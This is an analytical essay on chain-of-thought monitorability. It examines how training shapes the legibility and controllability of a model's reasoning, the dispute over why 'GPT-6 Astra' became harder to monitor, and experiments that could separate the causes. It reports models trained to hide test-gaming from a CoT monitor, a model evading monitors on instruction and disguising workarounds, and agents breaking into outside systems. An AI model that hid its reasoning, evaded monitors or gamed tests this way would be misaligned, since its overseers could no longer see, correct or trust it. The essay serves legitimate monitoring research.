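Hiding the CoT from the grader removes the most obvious problem, and it is still OpenAI's policy. But *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that a model's reasoning can become less informative even when the grader sees only the output.

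Training that grades only a model's answers can still make its CoT less revealing, through two mechanisms. The first is generalisation. The same network writes the CoT and the answer, so a model that learns to make its answers look safe may start to make its CoTs look safe too. The second arises because the model writes its answer after its CoT and bases it partly on what the CoT contains. Suppose it writes "I'll special-case the tests" in half of its attempts and something bland in the other half, and the bland attempts more often end in code that looks acceptable. RL makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely, including the bland reasoning, so the incriminating sentence becomes rarer.

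The paper introduces a countermeasure for each mechanism, and together they gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. Developers can therefore reduce the problem, but even if a company says it never trained on the CoT, its training may still have affected the CoT.

Rewarding short CoTs can also affect monitorability indirectly. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and their co-authors trained gpt-oss-120b with a length penalty that applied only when its answer was correct. An AI judge rated the CoTs for coverage and legibility on a scale of 0 to 4. After 200 steps, the average rating had dropped from 3.79 to 3.48 on difficult science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics. These modest losses fit the earlier finding that training for efficiency mostly but not always preserves monitorability.

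### RL that improves monitorability

Ordinary RL can also unintentionally make a model easier to monitor. OpenAI had seen this in the early steps of two frontier runs, and other researchers called it a "free gift". Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, 2026) tested when it occurs. They trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on mathematics, code, science, instruction following or a mixture. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format.

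To measure monitorability, the team mainly added hints to questions in several subjects and had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model act as the monitor. The best average g-mean² that each model reached depended on what it had trained on:

| Training data | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following only | 0.603 | 0.388 |
| Mathematics, code and science | 0.542 | 0.420 |
| All four together | 0.633 | 0.500 |
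| Mathematics, code and science, then instruction following | 0.639 | 0.566 |

Each column describes one starting model, so size, architecture and pretraining can't explain the differences within a column. For the DeepSeek model, the gap between the best and worst choice of data is 0.178.

Adding instruction-following tasks to the other three subjects helped both models. Training on instruction-following tasks alone worked better than training on a mixture of the other three in Qwen3-4B but worse in the DeepSeek model, so variety seems to matter too. The two-stage training in the last row ran for 1,200 steps, compared with 800 for the rest, which may account for part of its lead.

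Most of the improvement came early. Averaged over both models, training on mathematics alone raised g-mean² by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps, but it fell by 0.04 from that peak over the next 500. Training on everything raised it by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. The early gains are somewhat overstated because Xiong and colleagues used the best score in the period, and random variation alone would put the best of several scores above the starting point. But after training on science, Qwen3-4B became slightly less monitorable on science questions and clearly less so on code and on a test of deliberate underperformance.

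Capability generally rose during training, so the team could check whether monitorability rose with it. They found no consistent relationship. In the DeepSeek model, monitorability and task performance rose together in mathematics, but in other subjects one often fell as the other rose. In Qwen3-4B, the correlation between the two was negative in mathematics and positive in code. Training only on instruction following produced some of the largest gains in monitorability, without the steady rise in capability that most other runs had.

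This is the most direct evidence against the claim that higher capability by itself lowers monitorability, but it covers only small gains in two small models. It does not rule out a fall in monitorability that appears only over a much wider range of capability.

Higher scores were correlated with more predictable responses, more attention to the prompt and, often, less attention from the answer to the CoT. In a test built on hints, a model that attends more to the prompt will probably mention the hint more often, which makes the monitor more accurate. The same change might not help a monitor detect a plan that the model came up with by itself.

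### Two kinds of difficulty

Xiong and colleagues found that models were less monitorable on harder questions. This appears to contradict Dhoot's result and the argument that hard tasks force a model to reason in writing.

Xiong and colleagues compared harder and easier questions, while Dhoot made the hint harder to decode. A model that can't solve a physics problem can still copy an answer from the prompt, and copying takes no more reasoning on a hard problem than on an easy one. The model has to show that it is using a hint only when the hint takes work to decode. The protection that comes from a model needing to write out its reasoning therefore depends on how hard the misbehaviour is, which may have little to do with how hard the task is.

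OpenAI found that a given model becomes easier to monitor when it thinks for longer. But Xiong and colleagues found that allowing longer responses during training could reduce the gain in monitorability, even when it improved performance. So a developer can't assume that training a model to write longer responses will make it as monitorable as turning up its reasoning effort would.

### Why RL can lower or raise controllability

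The evidence on RL and controllability appears to conflict. CoT-Control tested successive versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model as it went through RL on mathematics, and the model's ability to control its CoT fell more than tenfold. Controllability was also lower after reasoning training than before it in four model families. But OpenAI reported in November 2026 that RL and model-generated data can increase controllability.

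One likely explanation is the content of the training. RL on mathematics rewards correct answers but not obedience to instructions about style, so the CoT becomes whatever helps to solve the problem. A commercial model's RL also includes tasks that reward following a user's instructions about format, tone or words to avoid. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes a form of generalisation that could carry the habit of following such instructions from the answer into the CoT.

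Training on model-generated data can shape the CoT more directly than RL on final answers, which doesn't specify how the reasoning is worded. Developers often have an existing model write examples and train a new model to imitate them. If the examples include reasoning, the new model learns the wording of that reasoning too. Examples in which the reasoning follows a requested style would teach the new model that such requests also apply to its CoT.

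Longer CoTs may account for some of the decline in OLMo. RL on mathematics usually makes CoTs much longer, which gives the model more sentences in which to make a mistake. Later RL that shortened the CoTs would reverse this effect.

RL can therefore raise controllability in some training runs and lower it in others. The direction probably depends on which tasks earn reward, how long the CoTs become and what the model imitated beforehand. Some of these factors may also conflict. Xiong and colleagues got their best monitorability scores with instruction-following data, but such data is also the most likely to teach a model to shape its CoT on request.

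### Training a model to be monitorable

Developers could also deliberately train models to be monitorable. The obvious method is to reward a model whenever a monitor judges it correctly, but according to *Monitorability Is Trainable*, earlier attempts produced limited and inconsistent gains, perhaps because a right-or-wrong signal carries little information about how the CoT should change. This method also requires developers to know in advance what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

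The method in that paper uses no monitor and no examples of misbehaviour. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the training checks how well each CoT predicts the answer that followed it:

reward = [log P(answer | its own CoT) − log(average of P(answer | each CoT))] ÷ answer length

Suppose a model writes four CoTs and gives a one-word answer after each. One answer has a probability of 0.8 given its own CoT and 0.2 given each of the other three, for an average of 0.35. The reward is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.35, or about 0.83. If all four CoTs made the answer equally likely, the reward would be zero, because reading the CoT would reveal nothing about the answer that the prompt didn't. The training caps the reward for the most informative CoTs so that it concentrates on the least informative ones.

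A model could exploit this objective by learning a code in which, say, the word "therefore" means option B. A second term discourages this by penalising the model for changing which answers follow from a given CoT. If "therefore" did not lead to option B before the training, the model is penalised for making it do so.

The researchers tested the method on a model that had learned to hide its cheating. They had trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write code that passed the tests it could see while avoiding detection by a CoT monitor. They kept a version that often failed hidden tests and didn't mention this in its CoT. A fixed monitor that read only the CoT then judged the model before and after the new training. The g-mean² column is calculated from the other two.

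| Model | Hacks caught | False alarms | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| After the new training, without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 |
| After the new training, with the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 |

The version without the penalty has the highest g-mean², but it would raise false alarms on a fifth of the honest runs, and it wrote working code much less often. The version with the penalty had the highest share of correct programs of the methods compared.

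Longer CoTs don't explain the improvement. When the team instead rewarded the model for every token of reasoning, its CoTs averaged almost the same length as with the new method (233 tokens against 237), but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its hacks. Longer CoTs may also not be the whole reason the smaller models were easier to monitor in OpenAI's comparison of model sizes.

The method also repaired much of the damage from the length penalty on gpt-oss-120b. On the science questions, it recovered 56.3% of the lost score and kept 80.2% of the token saving, and the researchers found no meaningful change in controllability once they controlled for CoT length. On competition mathematics, which was not part of the training, it recovered 23.6% of the lost score. In models that had not been damaged first, the method improved the prediction of unsafe behaviour on three benchmarks.

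A model may score higher after this training because it behaves as before and reveals more, or because it switches to behaviour that is easier to describe. The objective doesn't distinguish between the two. A developer would welcome either, but only the first makes existing misbehaviour more visible. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the hacks, so the training fell well short of making the model safe to monitor.

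### How far training can move one model

The Qwen2.5 experiment shows the widest range of monitorability for a single network. Two models started from the same pretrained 7-billion-parameter network, but the monitor almost never caught one model's hacks and caught the other's more than a third of the time. Neither size nor serial depth can explain any of that difference. Differences between companies' models could easily arise in the same way, since every company has its own mix of RL tasks, its own generated data and its own rules about what graders may see.

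Training may still not be the main cause of the differences between frontier models. The researchers set out to produce an extreme case, and normal training may change monitorability much less. Training is also not the only influence, since monitorability varied across OpenAI's family of models even when the company trained every model size on the same RL tasks.

Size, depth and pretraining could still limit what training can achieve. OLMo3-32B can't multiply large numbers without writing out the steps, so training it to stop writing them would also make it get the answers wrong. GPT-5.5 can do the multiplication without writing out the steps, so training could stop it from showing them without making it less accurate.

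## The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra combined a jump in capability with changes to its pretraining data and RL grading and, according to press reports, a looped architecture. Researchers inside and outside the company have since argued about which of these changes was responsible. Experiments that retrain one base model can test one change at a time, but commercial releases usually combine several.

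### Where monitorability fell

OpenAI ran both models through its monitorability evaluations, with Sol at high reasoning effort as the monitor. The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most CoT lengths when it read only the CoT, and it also did worse when it read the CoT together with the model's actions. It did better on Astra when it saw only actions and final outputs, partly because Astra's answers more often acknowledged a hint that had influenced them.

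Most of the fall came from Astra writing less. Its CoTs were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, and they often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. At medium reasoning effort, where the difference in length was large, Astra scored lower than Sol in almost every environment.

When OpenAI compared longer CoTs of similar length, the gap largely closed in three environments: secret side tasks, coding tasks that can't be completed within the rules, and health questions with missing evidence. The gap remained in tests of destructive actions and in health questions that included a patient's opinion. In these cases, the added material changed Astra's answers, but the reasons in the CoT looked independent of it.

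The necessity argument doesn't explain this remaining gap well. Giving weight to a patient's opinion takes almost no serial reasoning, so Sol could presumably also have done it without writing it in its CoT. Astra's CoTs were longer but often didn't mention the opinion, which suggests a weaker propensity to explain its reasoning.

Astra's wording was also less direct in places. On the coding tasks, Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code restructuring. OpenAI doesn't treat this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

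The size of the fall is uncertain. Sol may interpret its own style of reasoning better than Astra's, which would make Astra look less monitorable than it is. Some comparisons also depend on very few cases, because OpenAI reported results for some evaluations with as few as three examples of the relevant behaviour. In separate tests where OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, Astra evaded CoT-only monitors more often than Sol did. However, a sensitive monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught nearly all of its sabotage.

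### Control over the CoT

OpenAI measured controllability with the question-answering part of CoT-Control. It compared CoTs of similar length because longer ones are harder to control. Among CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. In one example, OpenAI told the models to alternate capital and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its CoT discussing whether to obey, Sol switched to symbols, and Astra wrote out the calculation in alternating letters.

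Matching CoTs by length doesn't control for problem difficulty. If Astra needs fewer tokens for most problems, its 1,000-token CoTs will tend to come from harder problems than Sol's. That could distort the comparison, but it is unlikely to account for a difference of almost 45 percentage points.

Another of OpenAI's examples suggests why controllability might rise with no-CoT capability. OpenAI asked which official had a certain nickname and told the models to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its CoT and still answered correctly. A model that doesn't need its CoT for a question can fill it with whatever the user asks for. OpenAI reports that the two abilities are correlated, and Tomek Korbak, who worked on the problem there, called the correlation strong across a few generations of models.

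Astra's controllability also rose during RL. OpenAI had found in March that controllability fell quickly with more post-training, and the company says it had not risen this way in previous models. Astra's architecture and pretrained base did not change during that RL, so neither can explain the rise by itself, but they may have determined how Astra responded to RL. A base model that can already answer without its CoT might learn to control the CoT, whereas an earlier model that did so would no longer reach the answer.

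### Half an hour of mathematics without writing

The UK's AISI tested Astra for OpenAI's system card and estimated the model's no-CoT time horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI covered the subject again in a broader report in December. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on that report, Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes.

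| Measurement | Astra | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| No-CoT time horizon, September | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes (Sol) |
| No-CoT time horizon, December | about 40 minutes | at most about 6 minutes |
| Instructions about the CoT followed, AISI's test | 93% | 48% (Sol) |
| Instructions about the CoT followed, OpenAI's test | 60.9% | 16.1% (Sol) |

The article doesn't explain why Astra's figure rose from 30.9 to 40 minutes. AISI had limited time for its September tests, so more runs, other problems or new estimates of how long students take could each have changed the result. The comparison figures also aren't equivalent, since 3.6 minutes is for Sol alone and 6 minutes is the highest for any earlier model tested. The rise from 30.9 to 40 minutes is about 0.4 of a doubling, which is small compared with the 3.1 doublings between Sol's 3.6 minutes and Astra's 30.9.

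A more serious concern is contamination. AISI warned that the September estimate might be too high because Astra could have seen some of the test problems, or their solutions, in training. A model can recall an answer without working it out, but the test would still count that answer as evidence of unwritten reasoning.

The time-horizon formula gives a rough idea of how much contamination it would take. Suppose Astra's true horizon were 9 minutes and its success rate fell with task length as in the earlier worked example (k = 2). It would then solve about 8% of 31-minute problems by reasoning, and would have to remember the answers to about 46% of the rest to reach 50%. That is a lot, but not impossible for competition problems, which people often discuss online. Older problems were also available to Sol's developers, so contamination would widen the gap between the models only if Astra had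 seen or retained more.

A separate test makes it less likely that contamination explains the whole jump. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on a different suite of tasks, which is not limited to mathematics. Astra solved nearly all of them, so the estimate is uncertain. The paper puts the horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could be as short as 8 minutes or as long as an hour. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that need serial reasoning, such as following chains of references, solving abstract puzzles and answering questions about cause and effect, and leaked competition problems would not explain those gains.

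AISI found that Astra has abilities that could help a model evade monitoring, but it did not test whether Astra evades monitors and made no claim about its overall monitorability. It also found Astra's reasoning generally understandable, though more compressed than Sol's and with more phrases of unclear meaning. The Stack, a technology news site, presented these results as confirmation that OpenAI had described Astra's monitoring problems correctly, which is a stronger claim than AISI made.

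### OpenAI's explanation

Korbak, who was at OpenAI when it released Astra, attributed the fall in monitorability to "a jump in intelligence", not to changes in architecture or direct pressure on the CoT. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also said the decline did not depend on architecture. TNW (2026) quotes Pachocki as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability", in which other companies abandon readable reasoning because they wrongly believe OpenAI has already done so.

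Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* gives a more detailed account with three causes. First, models now reason in more complex settings, where their thinking mixes with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary between text they grade and reasoning they don't. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining lets models do more without writing out any reasoning.

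Only the second of these is close to a pure capability explanation. The first is about training and resembles the finding that grading a model's outputs can make its chain of thought less revealing. The third is about pretraining quality. Pachocki and the researchers who blame training or pretraining therefore disagree less than the phrase "a jump in intelligence" suggests.

OpenAI's confidence also varies with the claim. In its system card, OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes were not specifically responsible for the rise in controllability, and "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of the CoT. The first claim does not cover no-CoT capability, and OpenAI reported in November that some architectural changes do improve no-CoT reasoning. If no-CoT reasoning and controllability are linked, architecture could have affected Astra's controllability indirectly.

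### How much depth Astra added

Shortly before the release, The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, another name for looping. Its source, a person who knew about the model's development, said that the technique improves performance but makes models reveal less of their thinking. The article added that this was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra. OpenAI has not published the model's architecture.

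Pachocki responded that the computing depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This is a small change by the standards of the earlier theory. Astra came out three and a half years after GPT-4. Redwood Research estimates that ordinary scaling takes about that long to double serial depth, so scaling alone could have made Astra twice as deep.

The statement rules out a model that reasons silently through thousands of loops, but looping could still have affected monitorability. The relevant comparison is with Sol, and if Sol was about as deep as GPT-4, Astra could be twice as deep as Sol.

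A doubling could matter a good deal. The trend in Merrill and Sabharwal's shuffling experiment implies that going from 12 layers to 24 lets a network follow a series more than five times as long. But those networks were small, and extra loops barely improved Ouro's results, so the effect in Astra could be much smaller. Looping also helped small base models reason better at the same total depth.

### Is the fall too large for the trend?

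Zvi Mowshowitz argues that capability gains explain much, but not all, of the decline. He would have expected a no-CoT time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes based on Astra's general abilities. The measured horizon was 30.9 minutes, 3.4 to 6.2 times as long, and he calls the unexplained remainder "dark matter".

Earlier forecasts support the claim that the jump was unusual. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon had doubled roughly every year. At that pace, going from Sol's result to Astra's would have taken about three years. The team that later tested Astra on a second suite had predicted from data up to April 2026 that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and might reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

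But a trend over time is a poor test of OpenAI's explanation, because the pace of capability growth may have changed. If no-CoT capability depends on perplexity, it should have grown faster since February 2026, when perplexity began to fall faster. A forecast based on earlier years would then have been too low even if nothing else had changed.

The size of Astra's capability gain also depends on the benchmark. Raschka notes in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of puzzles and generalisation, while Sol scored 7.8%. On an index of coding tasks, Astra was among the best models but not far ahead. A forecast based on the ARC-AGI-3 result would allow for a much larger fall in monitorability than one based on the coding index, and the capability explanation does not determine which to use.

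Mowshowitz gives other reasons to suspect a further cause. Controllability rose during RL after falling in earlier models, which suggests that either RL or the kind of base model it was applied to had changed. Newer pretraining data may also contain many discussions of how AI companies monitor chains of thought, from which a model could learn that someone is likely to read its reasoning. Mowshowitz also raises the possibility of accidental pressure on the CoT, which OpenAI considers unlikely but has not completely ruled out.

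Mowshowitz attributes the fall to situations in which a model would have something to hide, such as destructive actions, secret side tasks and some health questions. This would fit a model that had become more guarded about incriminating thoughts. The system card only partly supports this reading. At medium effort, Astra scored lower in almost all environments, and on secret side tasks its gap with Sol largely closed in longer CoTs. The gap remained on destructive actions, so guardedness could still explain it there.

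### Where looping could lead

Several critics worry more about what companies will build next than about why Astra's monitorability fell. According to TNW, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt called it extremely concerning that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". He is more worried that developers will increase looping until models do nearly all their reasoning in their activations. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, similarly said that once a company has adopted looping, it can increase it massively.

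Greenblatt illustrated the downside with an investigation into OpenAI agents that had broken into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators relied heavily on the agents' CoTs to work out what had happened. Greenblatt argued that the investigation would have been much weaker if the agents had reasoned in their activations instead.

Pachocki's figure for depth reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, had called the first reports very bad if true. After Pachocki's statement, Larsen described the change as a minor increase in opaque serial depth. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but thought that gradually moving from there to many loops would be extremely bad.

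These concerns apply even if looping didn't cause Astra's decline, because even an amount of looping with no measurable effect would make it easier to add more later. If looping did cause much of the decline, that wouldn't mean OpenAI intended to go further. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment holds in unfamiliar situations. The system card doesn't specify the limit.

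Within OpenAI, people disagree about how much to rely on the CoT. Joshua Achiam considers it too fragile to serve as a long-term safeguard. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that its eventual failure is no reason to break it early, while nothing is ready to replace it.

### Leaving Astra out of the perplexity trend

The strongest quantitative evidence that something besides pretraining quality affected Astra is draganover's December analysis. It fits the relation between perplexity and no-CoT capability without including Astra. According to Barlark's summary, Astra is about 6.6 standard deviations above that fit on one benchmark, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is about 8 above it on another. OpenAI's fit includes Astra, which makes the model appear to follow the trend.

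Leaving Astra out of the fit is the right way to test whether it follows the earlier pattern, because a line fitted to a few points is pulled towards any point far from the rest. As an invented example, suppose ten earlier models have log-perplexities with a standard deviation of 0.05, and Astra's is 0.15 below their average. Including Astra in the fit would halve its distance from the line, so if it were three doublings above the line fitted without it, it would be only one and a half above the line fitted with it.

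The figure of 6.6 standard deviations needs some care, though. If it refers only to how far the earlier models scatter around their own line, it ignores the uncertainty of extending that line to a lower perplexity. The expected error for a new model is

scatter × √(1 + 1/n + d²/S)

where n is the number of earlier models, d is the new model's distance from their average log-perplexity, and S is the sum of the earlier models' squared distances from that average. In the invented example this comes to scatter × √(1 + 0.1 + 0.9), or about 1.4 times the scatter, and 6.6 standard deviations shrink to 4.7. Astra would still be a clear outlier, but with ten models that is the sort of result one would expect by chance about once in several hundred cases, not once in billions.

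The gap in standard deviations also depends on how closely earlier models followed the line, so it doesn't by itself measure how much better Astra is than predicted. A gap of 6.6 standard deviations would mean a horizon about 1.6 times the prediction if earlier models typically missed the line by 0.1 of a doubling, and about 6 times the prediction if they typically missed it by 0.4.

If the gap is real, it counts against the simplest form of OpenAI's explanation. If perplexity measures intelligence, as Pachocki has proposed, the fit already accounts for Astra's jump in intelligence, so the jump can't also explain why Astra is above the line.

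### Four ways to end up above the line

Looping could produce the gap if it lets a model reason better than its perplexity implies. The improvement on serial tasks in the second suite fits this explanation, since small looped models did well on similar tasks, including following long chains of references. Better pretraining could also explain the improvement if it taught Astra more efficient methods for the same tasks.

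Contamination could produce the gap. OpenAI measures perplexity on code that it keeps out of training, so leaked benchmark answers would raise Astra's no-CoT score without improving its perplexity. A gap on two benchmarks is harder to explain this way than a gap on one, unless the training data for Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra included answers to both benchmarks.

Training after pretraining could have the same effect. Using RL or model-generated examples to teach a model to answer immediately would raise its no-CoT capability without changing the base model's perplexity. The system card confirms changes to the RL grading, but describes them as alignment improvements and doesn't connect them with unwritten reasoning.

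The fourth possibility is that the line is wrong, since its slope depends on only a few models from 2026. If no-CoT capability grows faster at low perplexity than the fit assumes, perplexity alone could put Astra above a straight line. One new model isn't enough to distinguish a jump from a bend in the trend. GPT-6.2 Astra adds less evidence than a second model normally would, because it comes from the same developer and probably shares much of Astra's design and training.

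Contamination is the least convincing of the four as a complete explanation. Even if it accounted for the whole gap in time horizons, it would not explain the shorter CoTs, the greater controllability or the lower monitorability scores. The evidence isn't enough to rank the other three, which could all have contributed.

### What one model can show

Between Sol and Astra, OpenAI changed the quality of the base model, the mix of pretraining data, the RL grading and, reportedly, the architecture. It may also have changed the tasks used in RL. The fall in monitorability between the two models is the combined effect of these changes, and measuring it more precisely would not show how much each one contributed.

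凤凰网 reports that Google DeepMind also found its Gemini 4 Argon less monitorable than earlier versions. This makes it slightly less likely that a cause specific to OpenAI fully explains the drop in monitorability. But Google, like OpenAI, changed more than one thing between models, and both companies may have made some of the same changes.

The evidence from Astra is more useful for ruling out simple claims than for choosing between causes. If Pachocki's figure is right, a model no more than twice as deep as GPT-4 can solve, without writing anything down, math problems that take a strong student half an hour. A limit on serial depth set well above that level would not have prevented Astra's decline in monitorability. The system card also gives reason to doubt that keeping graders away from the CoT is enough to preserve monitorability, since Astra's fell even though OpenAI is fairly confident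 that it applied no significant direct pressure.

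## Tests that would separate the explanations

A test that could settle what Astra can't would change one thing and hold the others still. The four explanations then predict different results.

### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions for four comparisons. In each one, the experimenter keeps everything else as equal as possible.

| Comparison | Capability | Size or pretraining quality | Serial depth | Later training |
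|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal capability, different sizes | No difference | Larger model is harder to monitor | No difference at equal depth | No difference |
| Equal perplexity, different depths | No difference at equal capability | No difference at equal size | Deeper model is harder to monitor | No difference |
| One base model, different later training | Difference only if capability changes | No difference | No difference | Clear difference |
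| One looped model, different loop counts | Difference only if capability changes | No difference at equal perplexity | More loops make it harder to monitor | No difference |

In the first comparison, the models should be equally capable both at their current settings and at their best, to avoid the objection that OpenAI's larger model was more capable. One way to do this is to train the small model on much more text and stop the large one early, so that they reach the same perplexity. Both would then get the same later training. If the small model instead catches up through extra RL, the large one will have the better base model, and pretraining quality could explain any difference in monitorability.

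Depth is hard to vary alone because adding layers also improves prediction. *Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) reports that results for small language models trained at a fixed width kept improving up to 128 layers. An experimenter therefore has to train the deeper model less to keep perplexity equal, and make it narrower to keep the number of parameters equal.

The number of layers can also overstate the depth a model uses, since many layers may contribute little. Vegesna and Dahal estimate the depth in use by turning the vector after each layer into a prediction of the next token, then finding the layer at which this prediction settles close to the final one. If a 60-layer model and a 120-layer model both settle at about layer 50, comparing them is a weak test of the effect of depth.

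Another test would compare a 32-layer model looped twice with a 64-layer model run once, to separate the effects of depth and looping. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from the Astra dispute, guesses that the looped model would be slightly easier to monitor, because repeating the same weights limits what it can compute. If only depth matters, the two should be equally easy to monitor. If parameter count matters, the 64-layer model should be harder to monitor, since it has about twice as many parameters. The looped model should be harder to monitor only if looping has some effect beyond the depth it adds.

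The explanation based on later training needs a more specific prediction than the one in the table. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier findings as inconsistent on whether RL harms monitorability. If a rise and a fall in monitorability both count as support, no result could refute the explanation. Researchers would have to first predict which rewards will lower monitorability and which will raise it, then train copies of one base model on each reward.

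An experimenter who varies the loop count should measure perplexity and pass rate at every setting, because extra loops can change both. Wang and colleagues checked pass rates in their Ouro experiment. They ran Ouro in software that ignores the model's gate for varying the number of loops, so every token went through all of them.

### An example with four models

Suppose researchers build a weak and a strong model at each of two sizes and measure g-mean² for all four. The numbers are invented.

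| | Low capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Large model | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The large model scores 0.20 lower than the small one at both levels of capability, while the strong model scores only 0.02 lower than the weak one at both sizes. In this example, size matters much more than capability.

Suppose the researchers have only the small, weak model and the large, strong one, which is roughly what a company's successive flagships provide. The models score 0.80 and 0.58, and the difference of 0.22 could come from capability or size. If the small, strong model would have scored 0.60 and the large, weak one 0.78, capability would account for 0.20 of the difference and size for 0.02. If those two scores were swapped, size would account for 0.20 and capability for 0.02. The flagships' scores would be the same in both cases, so testing them on more questions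 would measure the difference more precisely without showing where it came from.

The effects of size and capability may also depend on each other. If the large, strong model scored 0.40 instead of 0.58, higher capability would lower the score by 0.02 in small models and 0.20 in large ones, so there would be no single answer to whether size or capability was responsible.

If each of the four scores has a standard error of 0.03, the 95% range is about 0.14 to 0.26 for the average effect of size (0.20) and about −0.04 to 0.08 for the effect of capability (0.02). Researchers then couldn't tell whether capability has a small effect or none. The standard error also has to include differences between training runs, because two models trained in the same way may differ in monitorability by chance. Adding test questions doesn't reduce this error, so researchers would need to train several models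 for each cell.

Small, strong models and large, weak ones are unusual, so experimenters have to create them deliberately. They can vary reasoning effort, the amount of RL or the length of pretraining, but each of these could affect monitorability differently. OpenAI's comparison of model sizes, the nearest existing experiment, varied reasoning effort to match capability. Repeating it with models that differ in pretraining length would show whether the effect of size depends on how capability is matched.

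### What could spoil the comparison

CoT length is the hardest factor to control because capability affects it. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of Raschka's essay on Astra, summarises the view that stronger models need a shorter CoT, whatever their architecture, because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. Its example is GPT-5.6 Luna, which needs 80% more tokens than Sol, a model in the same family, to perform about as well. It adds that nobody calls Sol less interpretable for that reason. But it would be useful to test whether Sol is harder to monitor than Luna.

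If larger models are harder to monitor because they write shorter CoTs, comparing only CoTs of equal length removes the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It is better to report results both with and without length matching. Suppose a large model scores 0.20 below a small one on monitorability when CoT length is unrestricted, and 0.05 below it at equal length. Most of the gap is then associated with shorter CoTs, but a developer who deploys the large model still faces the full 0.20 gap.

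Changing the loop count can also change response length. When the larger Ouro model was directly instructed to hide the cue on the logic task, going from four loops to eight shortened its average response from 9,019 tokens to 7,561 and raised its pass rate from 71% to 79%. The comparison on that task therefore doesn't isolate the effect of loop count, although Wang and colleagues found no overall link between length and monitorability.

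If monitors differ in strength, capability can appear to affect monitorability when it doesn't. *Monitoring Monitorability* used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, OpenAI used Sol to monitor Astra, and Wang and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, so scores from the three are not comparable. Using the same monitor for every model helps, but that monitor becomes weaker relative to the models as they improve. In an early prototype of a monitoring test, evaluators gave agents a main software task and a secret side task, and a monitor looked for signs of anything besides the main task. When monitors could not read the agents' reasoning, agents that were more capable relative to the monitor completed more side tasks without being caught.

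An experimenter can check for this by repeating the test with several monitors, including one stronger than any model under test. Wang and colleagues also had two OpenAI models judge the logic task, and all three judges agreed in more than 90% of cases. That is reassuring for the logic task, but it was only one of eight, and similar models may share blind spots.

Training on test questions can spoil monitorability tests as well as no-CoT tests. OpenAI published most of its test data in April 2026, so later models may have been trained on the hints and the impossible coding tasks, and could recognise them as tests. A program that generates new problems for each test would prevent this, though it suits arithmetic and logic better than realistic agent work.

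Outsiders often can't see a commercial model's full CoT. In the side-task prototype, letting monitors read GPT-5's full reasoning raised their average catch rate from 52% to 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose only from 72% to 78%, but the evaluators had only summaries of its reasoning. The summaries may have left out the evidence, or monitors may have had little room to improve because they already caught Claude more often from its actions. The two models can't be meaningfully ranked by how much their CoTs reveal until someone tests both with full CoTs.

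Some models keep reasoning when a tester asks them to stop, as the perplexity studies found with Claude. With an open-weight model, the tester can insert the marker that ends the reasoning, which forces the model to start its answer. With a closed model, possibly only the company can do this.

When a lab doesn't disclose a model's parameter count, outsiders have to guess its size from price and speed, which also depend on hardware, profit margins and how many experts the model uses per token. There are also fewer independent models than appear on a chart, because some share a pretraining run. For claims about pretraining, twelve models from three runs are closer to three data points than to twelve. If size, depth, data quality and RL all increased from each run to the next, three data points can't separate their effects.

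### Do the tests measure monitorability?

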